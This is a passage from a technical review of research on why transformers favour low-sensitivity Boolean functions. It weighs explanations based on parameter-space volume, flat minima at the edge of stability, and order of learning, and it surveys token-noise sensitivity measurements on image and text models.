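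The gap between 0.63 and 1 understates the difference. A random function has on average one string of sensitivity zero, whereas the six-layer transformer above must have at least $n^{37.6}$ such strings once $n$ is large enough. A random function's average sensitivity is also $n/2$. Low-sensitivity functions are therefore rare among all functions, and the architecture strongly favours them.

### Trained models

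Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. They report 10 models per function in the text but 50 in the figure captions. All the FIRST and MAJORITY models learned their function perfectly. Sensitivities clustered at 1 for FIRST, and at 0 and around 50 for MAJORITY, as they should. The PARITY models had some strings of higher sensitivity but did not reach the correct profile, in which every string has sensitivity 100.

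The models showed a similar contrast between sparse parities and sparse majorities of 5 to 50 bits. But transformers can learn sparse parities in smaller problems. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned the parity of 4 bits out of 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, but did not generalize well with 5 bits out of 100. To learn a sparse parity, gradient-based methods need a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. This difficulty is not specific to transformers, so their failures on sparse parities are weak evidence for the volume account.

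LSTMs are a more serious problem for the volume account. They too have low sensitivity at Xavier initialization, but Bhattamishra and colleagues found that they easily learn PARITY on 40 bits, which transformers struggle to learn. Starting with a low-sensitivity function therefore does not by itself prevent a network from learning a highly sensitive one. The volume account needs a further reason why transformers do not move as far from their starting point as LSTMs do.

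### From random draws to training

Suppose we trained a transformer by random search, drawing parameter settings at random until one fits all the training data. The chance of ending with a particular function that fits the data would be proportional to the volume of the settings that compute it. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite 2021 work by Mingard and colleagues, which found that stochastic gradient descent ends at a given function about as often as random search would, across a range of architectures and data sets. If this also holds for transformers on bit strings, training should favour low-sensitivity functions because they occupy more volume.

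Kövér and colleagues add that fitting the data cannot give positive probability to a set that had zero volume beforehand. This is correct in Bayesian terms, but the argument is about functions on strings of every length. If all the training and test strings have 100 bits, only the volumes at that length matter, and they are positive for every function that the architecture can compute with some margin.

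A second link comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new data using the probability of good solutions before training. Kövér and colleagues cite a 2024 PAC-Bayes result by Buzaglo and colleagues for random networks that fit their training data exactly, and a 2025 extension by Dziugaite and Roy to networks that fit the data only approximately.

A function can occupy a tiny volume of parameter space and still be learnable from a modest data set, as long as the volume is not zero. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of parameter space computes the target function. A function that is wrong on a share $e$ of all strings fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-e)^m$. Once this probability is far below $p$, most settings that fit the data have an error below $e$. This takes somewhat more than $\ln(1/p)/e$ examples, which is about 6,900 for $p = 10^{-30}$ and $e = 1\%$. For PARITY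 at a given length, the number of examples needed would depend on the logarithm of its volume, which the theorem does not provide.

The argument also assumes that an optimizer behaves like random search. Gradient descent follows the loss downhill, so it can reach regions that random search would practically never find, and it can miss a region of reasonable size if the loss doesn't slope toward it.

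### Transformers that simulate Turing machines

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for a different design. Its transformers have causal masking and no layer normalization, and they may write out intermediate steps before answering. With $L$ layers, changing one token other than the last changes the output by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$. The paper also shows that this rate is the best possible.

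They call a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) non-tame if, on infinitely many inputs, changing a small part of the input changes the output. A small part is at most $Cn^{\alpha}$ symbols, for some constant $C$ and some $\alpha$ below 1. Arithmetic is non-tame because changing one digit can change the answer.

The proof is easiest to follow for a yes/no answer. The model answers yes if the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no", and the output layer adds a constant $b$ to the difference. Suppose two inputs of length $n$ differ in one token but need opposite answers. Before the model adds $b$, their score differences are at most $\delta_n$ apart, so $b$ must lie in an interval no longer than $\delta_n$. As the inputs get longer, $\delta_n$ goes to zero. For any choice of the other parameters, at most one value of $b$ can then work at every length, and a single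 value has zero volume. Unlike the theorem of Kövér and colleagues, this argument does not require a margin.

Longer answers and intermediate steps allow more possible outputs, and each pair of outputs adds another interval to consider. The theorem therefore limits how many different sequences of steps the model may use for one input. When changing a single token can change the answer, this number must grow more slowly than roughly $\sqrt{n}$. For arithmetic, Qiao and colleagues prove the result for one fixed rule that determines every step.

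The result covers trained models if the training algorithm produces parameters with a probability density. Such a model has zero probability of simulating a non-tame machine at every length. Qiao and colleagues regard the condition as clearly reasonable, but methods that set some weights exactly to zero violate it. Strictly, no computer meets it, because a computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and a finite set has zero volume.

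As with the earlier theorem, zero volume does not imply that a function is hard to learn in practice. For example, a machine that only copies its first symbol is non-tame. Intermediate steps do not avoid the problem, although they make PARITY much easier to learn at ordinary lengths.

Qiao and colleagues propose getting around the limit with an agent that calls the model repeatedly, performs one small operation at a time and stores the results in an external memory. They prove that such agents can simulate any Turing machine. On 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, the agent raised the language model GLM4.5-air's accuracy from 72.9% to 83.4%. The advantage reached 35 percentage points at 30 operators, but expressions this short cannot test a theorem about unlimited lengths.

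## Does training choose the flat, low-sensitivity solution?

A transformer trained on 128 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings could fit its data perfectly with any of $2^{896}$ Boolean functions, because the data don't constrain its output on the other 896 strings. There are three main explanations for why training might end with a low-sensitivity function. The optimizer may be unable to settle in sharp regions. Low-sensitivity functions may fill most of the parameter space that fits the data. Or training may learn the simple parts of a function first and stop once they fit the data.

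### How the step size limits curvature

Gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too steep for its step size. Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\,w.$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature $h$ is less than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$, the curvature must be below 200. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At 250, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so after ten steps the model is about 58 times as far away. In a network, the limit applies to the steepest direction, whose curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

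Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on the full training set typically operates at this limit. The largest eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall, but unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. Most of their networks were image classifiers, but they also included a transformer trained on text.

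Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2023 why the loss does not diverge at the edge of stability. When the parameters start to oscillate in the steepest direction, the oscillation pushes them towards lower curvature, an effect they called self-stabilization. Their analysis applies to any loss that meets certain assumptions and uses nothing specific to transformers. Theirs is the only result on training that Hahn and Rofin cite to connect their sharpness theorem to what transformers learn.

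The toy model with output $a \cdot b \cdot x$ shows both effects. If $x$ is $1$ or $-1$ and the model should return its input, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. At a perfect fit, the largest curvature is $2(a^2+b^2)$. This is 4 for $a = b = 1$ and 20,000 for $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, so gradient descent can settle in the second version only with a learning rate below 0.0001. If the current error is $e = ab - 1$, one step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the parameters to

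$$(a^2 - b^2)(1 - 4\eta^2 e^2).$$

As long as $e$ is small compared with $1/\eta$, every step with a nonzero error makes the two parameters more equal in size. Overshooting therefore moves the model towards flatter solutions. With infinitely small steps, the imbalance would never change.

But all these solutions compute the same function. The limit on curvature can affect sensitivity only if a function has no parameter setting that is flat enough, as the sharpness theorem implies for PARITY on very long strings. Gradient descent also does not search for the flattest solution. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, curvature usually rose until it hit the limit.

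### Adam and normalization layers

Transformers usually train with Adam or AdamW, which shorten the steps for parameters with large recent gradients. The stability limit therefore applies to the rescaled curvature. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2022 that, with Adam's usual momentum setting and full batches, this curvature levels off near $38/\eta$. The ordinary curvature can keep growing, because Adam shortens its steps in steep directions. Hahn and Rofin trained their models with AdamW, so the $2/\eta$ limit does not apply directly to those models.

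In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant $c$ leaves the loss unchanged but divides the curvature by $c^2$. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the curvature until it reaches the stability limit. Lyu, Li and Arora proved in 2022 that gradient descent then gradually reduces a version of sharpness that does not depend on the size of the weights.

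The theorem requires that rescaling the weights leave the loss unchanged. This is not generally true of a transformer, because the vector that the residual connection carries past a layer does not shrink when the layer's weights do. Part of the effect may still occur in transformers.

### From stable parameters to smooth inputs

Ma and Ying linked stability directly to sensitivity in 2021, using the fact that the first layer of an ordinary network multiplies its weights by the input. Let $h = Wx$ be the result of that multiplication, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $h$. The gradient with respect to $W$ has length $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ has length at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|$. Therefore

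$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

If the model fits its data perfectly under mean squared error, the sum of the curvatures in all directions is twice the average squared length of the parameter gradient. A flat minimum therefore has small parameter gradients at the training examples. By the inequality, the input gradients there are small too, unless $\|W\|$ is large compared with $\|x\|$. Ma and Ying combined this with a condition for stochastic gradient descent (which uses random batches) to stay near a minimum.

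Their result is for feed-forward networks, and the step of the argument that goes through the first layer fails for a transformer that uses the same embedding matrix at every position. The gradient for that matrix sums contributions from all positions, which can cancel. For example, if the output rises with the first token and falls equally with the second, the contributions cancel when the two tokens are the same, even though the output depends on both.

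This step would hold if sharpness were measured with respect to learned positional encodings. The model adds each encoding to a token's vector, so the output has the same gradient with respect to both, and flatness with respect to the encodings limits the gradient at each token. But Hahn and Rofin leave positional encodings out of their measure. A small gradient at each token also doesn't limit the effect of flipping a bit, because the flip replaces one vector with another some distance away, and a function can be flat at both vectors while changing sharply between them.

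### Training on part of the data

Hahn and Rofin tested the effect of training using random yes/no functions of 10-bit strings. For each of ten functions, they drew ten training sets at each of three sizes (128, 256 and 512 strings). They trained a transformer on each set and used it to label all 1,024 possible strings. The functions the transformers learned had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the smallest training sets produced the least sensitive ones.

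Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, some with the original function's labels and some with the labels that the first transformer had produced. The models that fitted the first transformer's labels were flatter, even when sharpness was measured only on the strings in the original training set. Training new models makes the comparison fairer because both groups have to match a complete set of labels.

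The drop in sensitivity is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because a crude learner would show the same pattern. A random function on 10 bits has an average sensitivity of about 5. A model that memorized its training set and answered yes to every other input would average about 1.2 with 128 training examples, 2.2 with 256 and 3.8 with 512. Bhattamishra and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs is better evidence that transformers in particular are biased toward low sensitivity.

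The flatness result supports the theory more directly, because sensitivity and sharpness are associated even at 10 bits. It does not show that flatness determined which function the first transformer learned, because any process that favours low-sensitivity functions would produce the same result if those functions happen to have flatter minima.

Hahn and Rofin also argue that a flat minimum of the training loss restricts the whole function, even if no two strings in the training set differ in a single bit. For a fixed model, the average sharpness over many random training sets equals the sharpness over all strings, so their theorem applies to both. But a trained model depends on its training set and might be flatter on those strings than on others, so the argument requires an additional bound on this difference.

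### Which parts of a function come first

A different explanation is that training learns low-degree parts of a function faster. Vasudeva and colleagues prove a limited version for transformers with linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simple rescaling of the scores. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks in which the parameters barely move during training. Under this approximation, the network behaves like linear regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, $K(x,y)$.

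For these transformers, $K(x,y)$ depends only on how many bits $x$ and $y$ share. Every product of $k$ bits then has the same eigenvalue $\mu_k$, which sets how fast training learns that product. After a training time $t$, the remaining error in that part of the function is proportional to $e^{-\mu_k t}$. The proposition states that

$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \dots$$

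This does imply that PARITY is slow to learn in this approximation. The eigenvalues of all $2^n$ products add up to $K(x,x)$. PARITY has the smallest eigenvalue among the $2^{n-1}$ products whose degree is even if $n$ is even, or odd if $n$ is odd, so its eigenvalue is at most $K(x,x)/2^{n-1}$. For 20 bits, that is less than two millionths of $K(x,x)$.

The result gives little information about the functions that transformers learn well. It allows all the eigenvalues to be equal, in which case FIRST would be as slow to learn as PARITY. It also does not compare even degrees with odd ones, so it cannot rank a single bit against a product of two bits. Vasudeva and colleagues call this a weak spectral bias. Their proof builds on earlier work on other neural networks and gives no reason to expect a stronger bias in transformers. A real transformer can move its attention towards useful tokens during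 training, which a fixed kernel rules out.

Language models provide more direct evidence. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) trained a standard transformer with four attention blocks on Wikipedia text, then tested it on artificial versions of that text that preserved interactions only among limited numbers of tokens. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the model's loss was similar on all the versions. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the versions limited to interactions among few tokens but continued to improve on those that included interactions among more tokens.

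Rende and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simplified model. They trained three layers of attention, with weights that did not depend on the input, on artificial data with interactions among four tokens. The loss levelled off first at the best value achievable with interactions between pairs of tokens, then at the best value for triples, before the model learned the full four-token interaction. The layers changed in order from last to first. In a two-layer version with all weights starting at zero, the first layer affects the output only through the second layer's weights, so it has no gradient until those weights move away from zero.

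The order of an interaction resembles the degree of a product of bits, although it is not a measure of sensitivity. If a transformer trained on bit strings also learns low-degree products first, it may fit a small training set before it learns any high-degree ones. But learning in this sequence does not by itself make the final function simple. In these experiments, the models went on to learn higher-order interactions when the data contained them.

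### Sparse or insensitive

A function on bit strings that depends on few bits also has low average sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues designed a task with artificial tokens to separate the two properties. Each label has one special token, which appears in all of its examples, and a larger set of common tokens. Most of the common tokens in an example come from the correct label's set. A model can therefore classify every example either by looking for the special token or by taking a majority vote among the common ones.

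Sensitivity here is the chance that replacing one input token with a randomly drawn token changes the answer. The first version had three copies of the special token, and the common tokens favoured the correct label by three to two. The second had one special token, and the majority was twelve to five.

| Version | Sensitivity using the special token | Sensitivity using the majority | What the model learned |
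|---|---|---|---|
| 3 special tokens, majority of 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.288 | Special token |
| 1 special token, majority of 12 to 5 | 0.034 | 0 | Majority |

Vasudeva and colleagues tested which rule a one-layer transformer had learned by replacing the special token with the one for the other label. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second. The model used the special token only when this was the less sensitive choice, so it did not simply prefer rules that depend on few tokens.

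However, the less sensitive rule also had the stronger training signal. Suppose attention is equal everywhere and the output is a weighted sum of token counts, with all weights starting at zero. After one gradient step, the special token's contribution to the correct answer is proportional to the square of its number of copies. The common tokens' contribution is proportional to the square of their lead, divided by the number of different common tokens per label (16 in the first version and 20 in the second). The relative contributions of the special and common tokens are therefore 9 and 0.06 in the first version, and 1 and 2.45 in the second. Gradient descent would favour the same rules even if sensitivity had no influence of its own. A version in which the more sensitive rule had the stronger signal would separate the effect of sensitivity from that of signal strength.

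### Changes after the data are fitted

Some models fit their training data long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its training accuracy levelled off by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800.

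Sensitivity to small noise in the vectors for the numbers fell steadily from epoch 3,000, well before test accuracy improved. The parameter norm stayed flat until about epoch 9,800, so neither it nor accuracy showed this early change. Sensitivity rose briefly after the model had generalized. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that the model's first general solution was less robust than the one it later settled on.

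In this run, training first fitted the data with a more sensitive solution, then moved toward a less sensitive one. This is hard to explain by order of learning alone, because under that account simple solutions come first. Flatness could explain the later movement, but the experiment did not track flatness. A model can also become less sensitive to small noise by growing more confident in its existing answers, without changing the rule it uses.

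### When the bias leads to the wrong function

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which low sensitivity is a disadvantage. They labeled each string, then flipped each of its bits with probability $p$. They trained a model only on the noisy strings with the original labels and tested it on clean strings.

When some bits of a string may have been flipped, the best guess is the most likely label of the original string. For PARITY, and for MAJORITY on an odd number of bits, this is the label the original function gives the noisy string. Transformers did well on versions of these functions that depended on only a few input bits. With 2,000 examples of a majority over 3 or 5 bits, the median transformer of 300 outperformed the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

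For most functions, noise makes the best guess less sensitive than the true function. Peters and colleagues show that for a random function on many bits, the average sensitivity of the best guess is about

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right),$$

compared with $n/2$ for the function itself. At a flip rate of 20%, this is $0.34n$. They trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depended on a few of 10 bits. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but generally failed on clean ones unless the true function and the best guess were nearly the same.

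These failures can be explained without a bias towards low sensitivity, because the less sensitive function also predicts the training data better. To reduce this problem, Peters and colleagues searched for a function that was almost as accurate on noisy data as its less sensitive rival. They chose one that answers yes if exactly three or four of eight bits are ones, and used noise that flips bits at a rate of 20%. The rival also answers yes for two ones. These definitions imply that the true function has an accuracy of 62.0% on noisy strings and an average sensitivity of 3.5, compared with 62.4% and 2.6 for the rival.

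The transformers moved towards the rival function. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but because they memorized their training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward was the right strength. (The abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the experiments penalize low sensitivity.) The reward did not help with a majority over four bits, where the rival was much more accurate on the noisy data.

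This is suggestive evidence that low sensitivity can determine which of two functions a model learns when both fit almost equally well. But the accuracy gap is not zero. A noisy string with two ones has the label yes 51.8% of the time, so a model that estimated this probability exactly would still choose the rival function. The reward would also push a model towards the more sensitive function whether or not the model had a bias against it. Since the study did not measure sharpness, it can't show where any such bias comes from.

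### How well the theory predicts learning

Altabaa and colleagues compared the sensitivity theory with six others. The theories' overall scores are hard to compare because the sensitivity theory makes predictions for fewer tasks. The next table shows the number of correct predictions on only the tasks that all seven theories cover. The first column of scores is for test inputs of the same length as the training inputs, and the second is for longer test inputs.

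| Theory | Same length (9 tasks) | Longer inputs (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 8 | 6 |
| Star-free languages | 7 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 6 | 5 |
| $\mathsf{AC}^0$, $\mathsf{TC}^0$, MPC and BAPO (each) | 5 | 4 |

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs move information between positions only by counting earlier positions with some property. The star-free languages are a class of string patterns that excludes periodic counting, such as checking whether a count is odd or even. The other four theories compare transformers with circuits or with systems that exchange limited information.

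$\mathsf{TC}^0$ and MPC classify all nine tasks as easy, which is correct for five of them. The sensitivity theory differs only on PARITY, so it scores one point higher. The paper's text and table are inconsistent on whether the sensitivity theory predicts that binary addition is hard. The scores here follow the table, and the other reading would raise them to 7 and 6.

The theory does not explain why the small transformers learned one of two related tasks but not the other. They learned the parity of a few fixed bits, although they rarely succeeded on inputs of 64 or more bits. They failed to learn the parity of two or three bits when the input specified which bits to use. Both tasks have low sensitivity, so the difficulty of the second must come from combining retrieval with parity.

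The theory was even less accurate for pretrained language models, correctly predicting the results for two of the seven applicable tasks when the models' reasoning was switched off. For example, the models failed at MAJORITY on long inputs, although small transformers trained from scratch learned it. Pretraining and tokenization may matter more here than the architecture's biases.

C-RASP scores higher, but it describes what transformers can express, not what they learn. Its prediction for PARITY seems to be right for the wrong reason. With 65,536 training examples of 8 bits, the models reached a training accuracy of only 50% to 59%. Only 256 strings of 8 bits exist, so the examples practically determine the function. The models failed to find the only solution, rather than preferring a simpler function that also fits. Hahn and Rofin successfully trained models on PARITY at longer lengths,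 so this failure must also depend on details of the model and its training.

### Flatness, volume or order of learning

These explanations are hard to separate because they overlap. Suppose the parameter settings that compute a function form a ball. Halving the ball's radius makes the function more sensitive to parameter changes, and in a model with 250,000 parameters it also divides the volume by $2^{250{,}000}$. Training could therefore reach a flatter function either because the optimizer avoids sharp regions or because the flatter function fills more of parameter space. Low-degree functions may also be both flatter and easier to learn first.

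The architecture influences all three. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced a transformer's nonlinear functions with ones tuned to a particular task, then trained new models from scratch. On some arithmetic tasks, the new models learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. The optimizer's preference for flat regions is therefore not the full explanation. However, Teney and colleagues did not measure sensitivity or sharpness, so their results do not support one alternative over the other.

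The mechanism that favors flat solutions is clearest in plain gradient descent, where the step size sets a hard limit on curvature. Its link to sensitive functions in transformers is much weaker, because the sharpness theorem concerns very long inputs, AdamW changes the limit, and none of the experiments above tested whether changing the learning rate changes sensitivity.

Volume explains more of the results on bit strings with fewer assumptions. Transformers with random weights already have low sensitivity, and a small training set rules out fewer of the functions they tend to compute. An optimizer that drifts among solutions after fitting the data would tend to end up in larger regions of parameter space, which could explain the late decline in sensitivity on modular addition. But LSTMs can start with low sensitivity and still learn PARITY, so volume at initialization cannot explain every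 result.

Order of learning has the most direct support from training on real text, and it fits the artificial-token task at least as well as a preference for low sensitivity does. It explains why a model might stop at a simple function, but not why sensitivity would fall long after the model has fitted its data. For now, volume and order of learning seem to explain the low-sensitivity bias better than flatness does. Flatness may matter more in explaining why PARITY is hard to reach.

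Repeating the partial-data experiment with plain gradient descent and a wide range of step sizes would test whether the bias comes from the limit on curvature, from volume or from the order of learning. Smaller steps should lead to more sensitive functions if the limit on curvature causes the bias, but should hardly change sensitivity in the other two cases.

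## Measuring sensitivity in image and text models

Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether the low-sensitivity bias extends beyond bit strings by applying random noise to one patch or token instead of flipping a bit. They used this measure, called token-noise sensitivity, to compare transformers with several other kinds of network on photographs and text.

### From flipped bits to noisy tokens

Suppose an input $X$ has $T$ tokens. In an image, the vector of a token holds the pixel values of one patch. In text, it is the token's embedding, the learned vector that represents a word or part of a word. Let $X^{(t)}$ be the same input with noise added to token $t$ only, where each entry of the noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Token-noise sensitivity is

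$$S = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(X)\neq\hat{y}(X^{(t)})\bigr]\right],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, the term in the sum is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over examples and noise. Dividing by $T$ makes this a share, so it corresponds to average sensitivity divided by $n$. Boolean average sensitivity covers every possible string, whereas this measure covers only the examples in a data set.

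Vasudeva and colleagues considered replacing each token with a random one, as in their artificial-token task. But a random word or patch can be very different from the original, whereas flipping a bit gives a neighbouring string. With noise, the researcher can choose the size of the neighbourhood by setting $\sigma^2$.

Measured sensitivity depends strongly on the noise level. Suppose that noise changes a prediction only if it moves some score past a boundary 2 units away. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 does this 2.3% of the time, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 does it 16% of the time. Two models are therefore comparable only at the same noise level. Even then, the model whose scores are further from the boundary will look less sensitive, although both may use the same rule.

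The main experiments used large noise, so they mostly measure what happens when noise overwhelms one token. For the text models, Vasudeva and colleagues applied layer normalization to each embedding, which gives its entries a variance of about 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. The noisy vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the original, so little of the word remains. For small photographs, the noise variance was 1, which is at least as large as the variation among the pixels under the usual ways of scaling them.

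### Vision transformers against other image models

Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity on training images because they wanted to know which functions training prefers, and differences in generalization could distort results on test images. They added noise to every patch five times and used about 30% of the training set. They trained all the networks with stochastic gradient descent, except the ImageNet models, which were pretrained, and compared networks with similar training accuracy.

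| Data set | Noise variance | Model | Token-noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 | DenseNet-121 | 0.3673 |
| | | ConvMixer | 0.0829 |
| | | ResNet-18 | 0.0827 |
| | | ViT-small | 0.0050 |
| | | ViT-simple | 0.0014 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1 | ResNet-18 | 0.0516 |
| | | ViT-small | 0.0147 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | MLP, leaky ReLU | 0.0559 |
| | | MLP, sigmoid | 0.0505 |
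| | | Small convolutional network | 0.0453 |
| | | Vision transformer | 0.0098 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 15 | ConvNeXt V2-Tiny | 0.0342 |
| | | ViT-L/16 | 0.0191 |

DenseNet, ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the models with "ViT" in their names are vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, ViT-small had 8 layers with 32 heads each, and ViT-simple had 6 layers with 16 heads each. The transformer for Fashion-MNIST had 2 layers, and the MLPs in the same comparison had 2 hidden layers of 512 and 128 units.

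A CIFAR-10 image contains 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise to a patch changes ViT-small's prediction for an average of 0.3 patches per image, compared with 5 for ResNet-18 and 24 for DenseNet-121.

ConvMixer helps explain the difference because it also divides images into patches but processes them with convolutions instead of attention. Its sensitivity is almost the same as ResNet-18's, so using patches is not enough to make a model insensitive. But the two convolutional networks differ in sensitivity by a factor of more than four, so other design details matter too.

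The learning rates also differed, from 0.001 for ResNet-18 to 0.1 for ViT-small and 0.2 for ViT-simple. In plain gradient descent, larger learning rates prevent convergence to sharper minima, so they might also reduce sensitivity. But the differences in learning rate are unlikely to explain the whole gap. ConvMixer was 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small, although its learning rate of 0.06 was not far from ViT-small's. On Fashion-MNIST, the leaky-ReLU MLP was nearly six times as sensitive as the transformer at the same learning rate of 0.1.

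Vasudeva and colleagues also varied the conditions one at a time on CIFAR-10. Training ViT-small with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent raised its sensitivity slightly. Changing its number of layers or heads made almost no difference. The transformers had lower sensitivity at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise increased.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about architecture. ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt V2-Tiny both reached 85% accuracy on training and validation images, but ViT-L/16 has roughly ten times as many parameters. Their sensitivities differ by less than a factor of two, and the difference in size or pretraining might explain that gap.

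### Language transformers against LSTMs

For text, Vasudeva and colleagues trained models from scratch to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The pairs came from MRPC, which has 4,076 training examples, and QQP, which has 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. They compared a four-layer LSTM with a four-layer version of RoBERTa, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other. A variant of RoBERTa replaced softmax with ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero.

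| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, softmax attention | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa, ReLU attention | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The LSTM was 75 times as sensitive as ordinary RoBERTa on MRPC but only three times as sensitive on QQP. The QQP comparison is more trustworthy because that data set is larger. A sensitivity as low as 0.002 could also come from a model that gives nearly the same answer for every pair, so it means little without the model's accuracy.

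LSTMs were more sensitive even with untrained, random weights. The models ranked in the same order of sensitivity on validation data and with a noise variance of 4. RoBERTa was slightly less sensitive with 4 layers than with 8 or 12, while depth made little difference to the LSTM's sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax attention is more sensitive than ReLU attention because it encourages a model to rely on a few tokens.

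The LSTM was also more sensitive to noise near the end of the text than near the beginning, probably because it repeatedly updates its memory as it processes the text. RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, except for peaks at the special token that marks the start of the input. Models of this type gather information about the whole text at that token, so noise there can disrupt the answer directly.

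Part of this evenness comes from letting tokens attend in both directions. GPT-2, whose causal masking prevents this, was more sensitive than RoBERTa, and somewhat more sensitive to recent tokens than to earlier ones. Its overall sensitivity was still well below the LSTM's.

### Concentrated noise and spread-out noise

Vasudeva and colleagues repeated some of these measurements with weaker noise added to the whole input at once. They chose the noise strength so that the transformers' sensitivity would be similar to their sensitivity to noise on one token.

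| Model and data set | Noise on one token | Noise on the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0827 | 0.0172 |
| ViT-small, CIFAR-10 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 |
| LSTM, QQP | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The ratio between the two models fell from 17 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from 3 to 2.2 on QQP. Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that noise on single tokens is the better measure because it separates the architectures more clearly. This reasoning is partly circular, since they select the measure that best supports the difference they are trying to show.

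The total amounts of noise in the two CIFAR-10 tests are similar. A patch contains 48 numbers, so noise of variance 1 on one patch has an expected squared length of 48. The whole image contains 3,072 numbers, so noise of variance 0.025 has an expected squared length of 77. Concentrating the noise in one patch made ResNet-18 about five times as sensitive but made ViT-small slightly less sensitive. ViT-small's advantage over ResNet-18 is therefore mainly that it withstands heavy noise in one patch.

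Attention could cause this by diluting the effect of each patch, which usually gets only a small share of the attention. Layer normalization may also contribute, because when noise makes a patch's vector very long, it shrinks the vector back to a standard length before it can affect the other patches. The theory of sensitive functions relies on layer normalization to magnify vectors with little variance, but here it would do the opposite. Filling a patch with plain grey instead of noise would help separate the effect of extreme values from that of lost information.

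### Training a model to be less sensitive

Because sensitivity is easy to estimate by sampling, it can also serve as a training target. Vasudeva and colleagues tried two methods on ViT-small. The first adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to whole training images but keeps their labels. The second adds noise with a variance of 1 to one random patch and penalizes the change in the model's outputs:

$$\text{loss} + 0.25\,\bigl\|f(X) - f(X^{(t)})\bigr\|^2.$$

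For weak noise, the expected penalty is roughly proportional to the squared gradient of the outputs with respect to that patch. The model therefore learns outputs that change less around the training images. The ordinary loss prevents it from giving every image the same output.

Both methods lowered token-noise sensitivity and improved accuracy on many kinds of corrupted images. The second also reduced sharpness. The penalty measures something slightly different from token-noise sensitivity, because shrinking all of a model's outputs lowers the penalty without changing any prediction.

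### Noise stability as an alternative

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity for modern models. The measure's mathematical theory is about bits and does not carry over naturally to vectors of real numbers. They also argue that the measure fails to explain why language models depend so strongly on a few tokens.

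Their alternative disturbs all coordinates together. Let $X$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, let $Z$ be another such vector, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. Then

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z, \qquad \mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,f(Y)\bigr].$$

Each entry of $Y$ has correlation $\rho$ with the matching entry of $X$. For yes/no functions of bits, noise stability is one minus twice the probability that the output changes. Flipping each bit with 5% probability corresponds to $\rho = 0.9$.

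As with average sensitivity, noise stability depends on the degrees of the products that make up a function. Noise multiplies the contribution from degree $k$ by $\rho^k$, so it suppresses high degrees most. (For real numbers, Hermite polynomials take the place of products of bits.) If a function keeps a share $1-\delta$ of its maximum stability, the share of its squared weight at degree $D$ or above is at most

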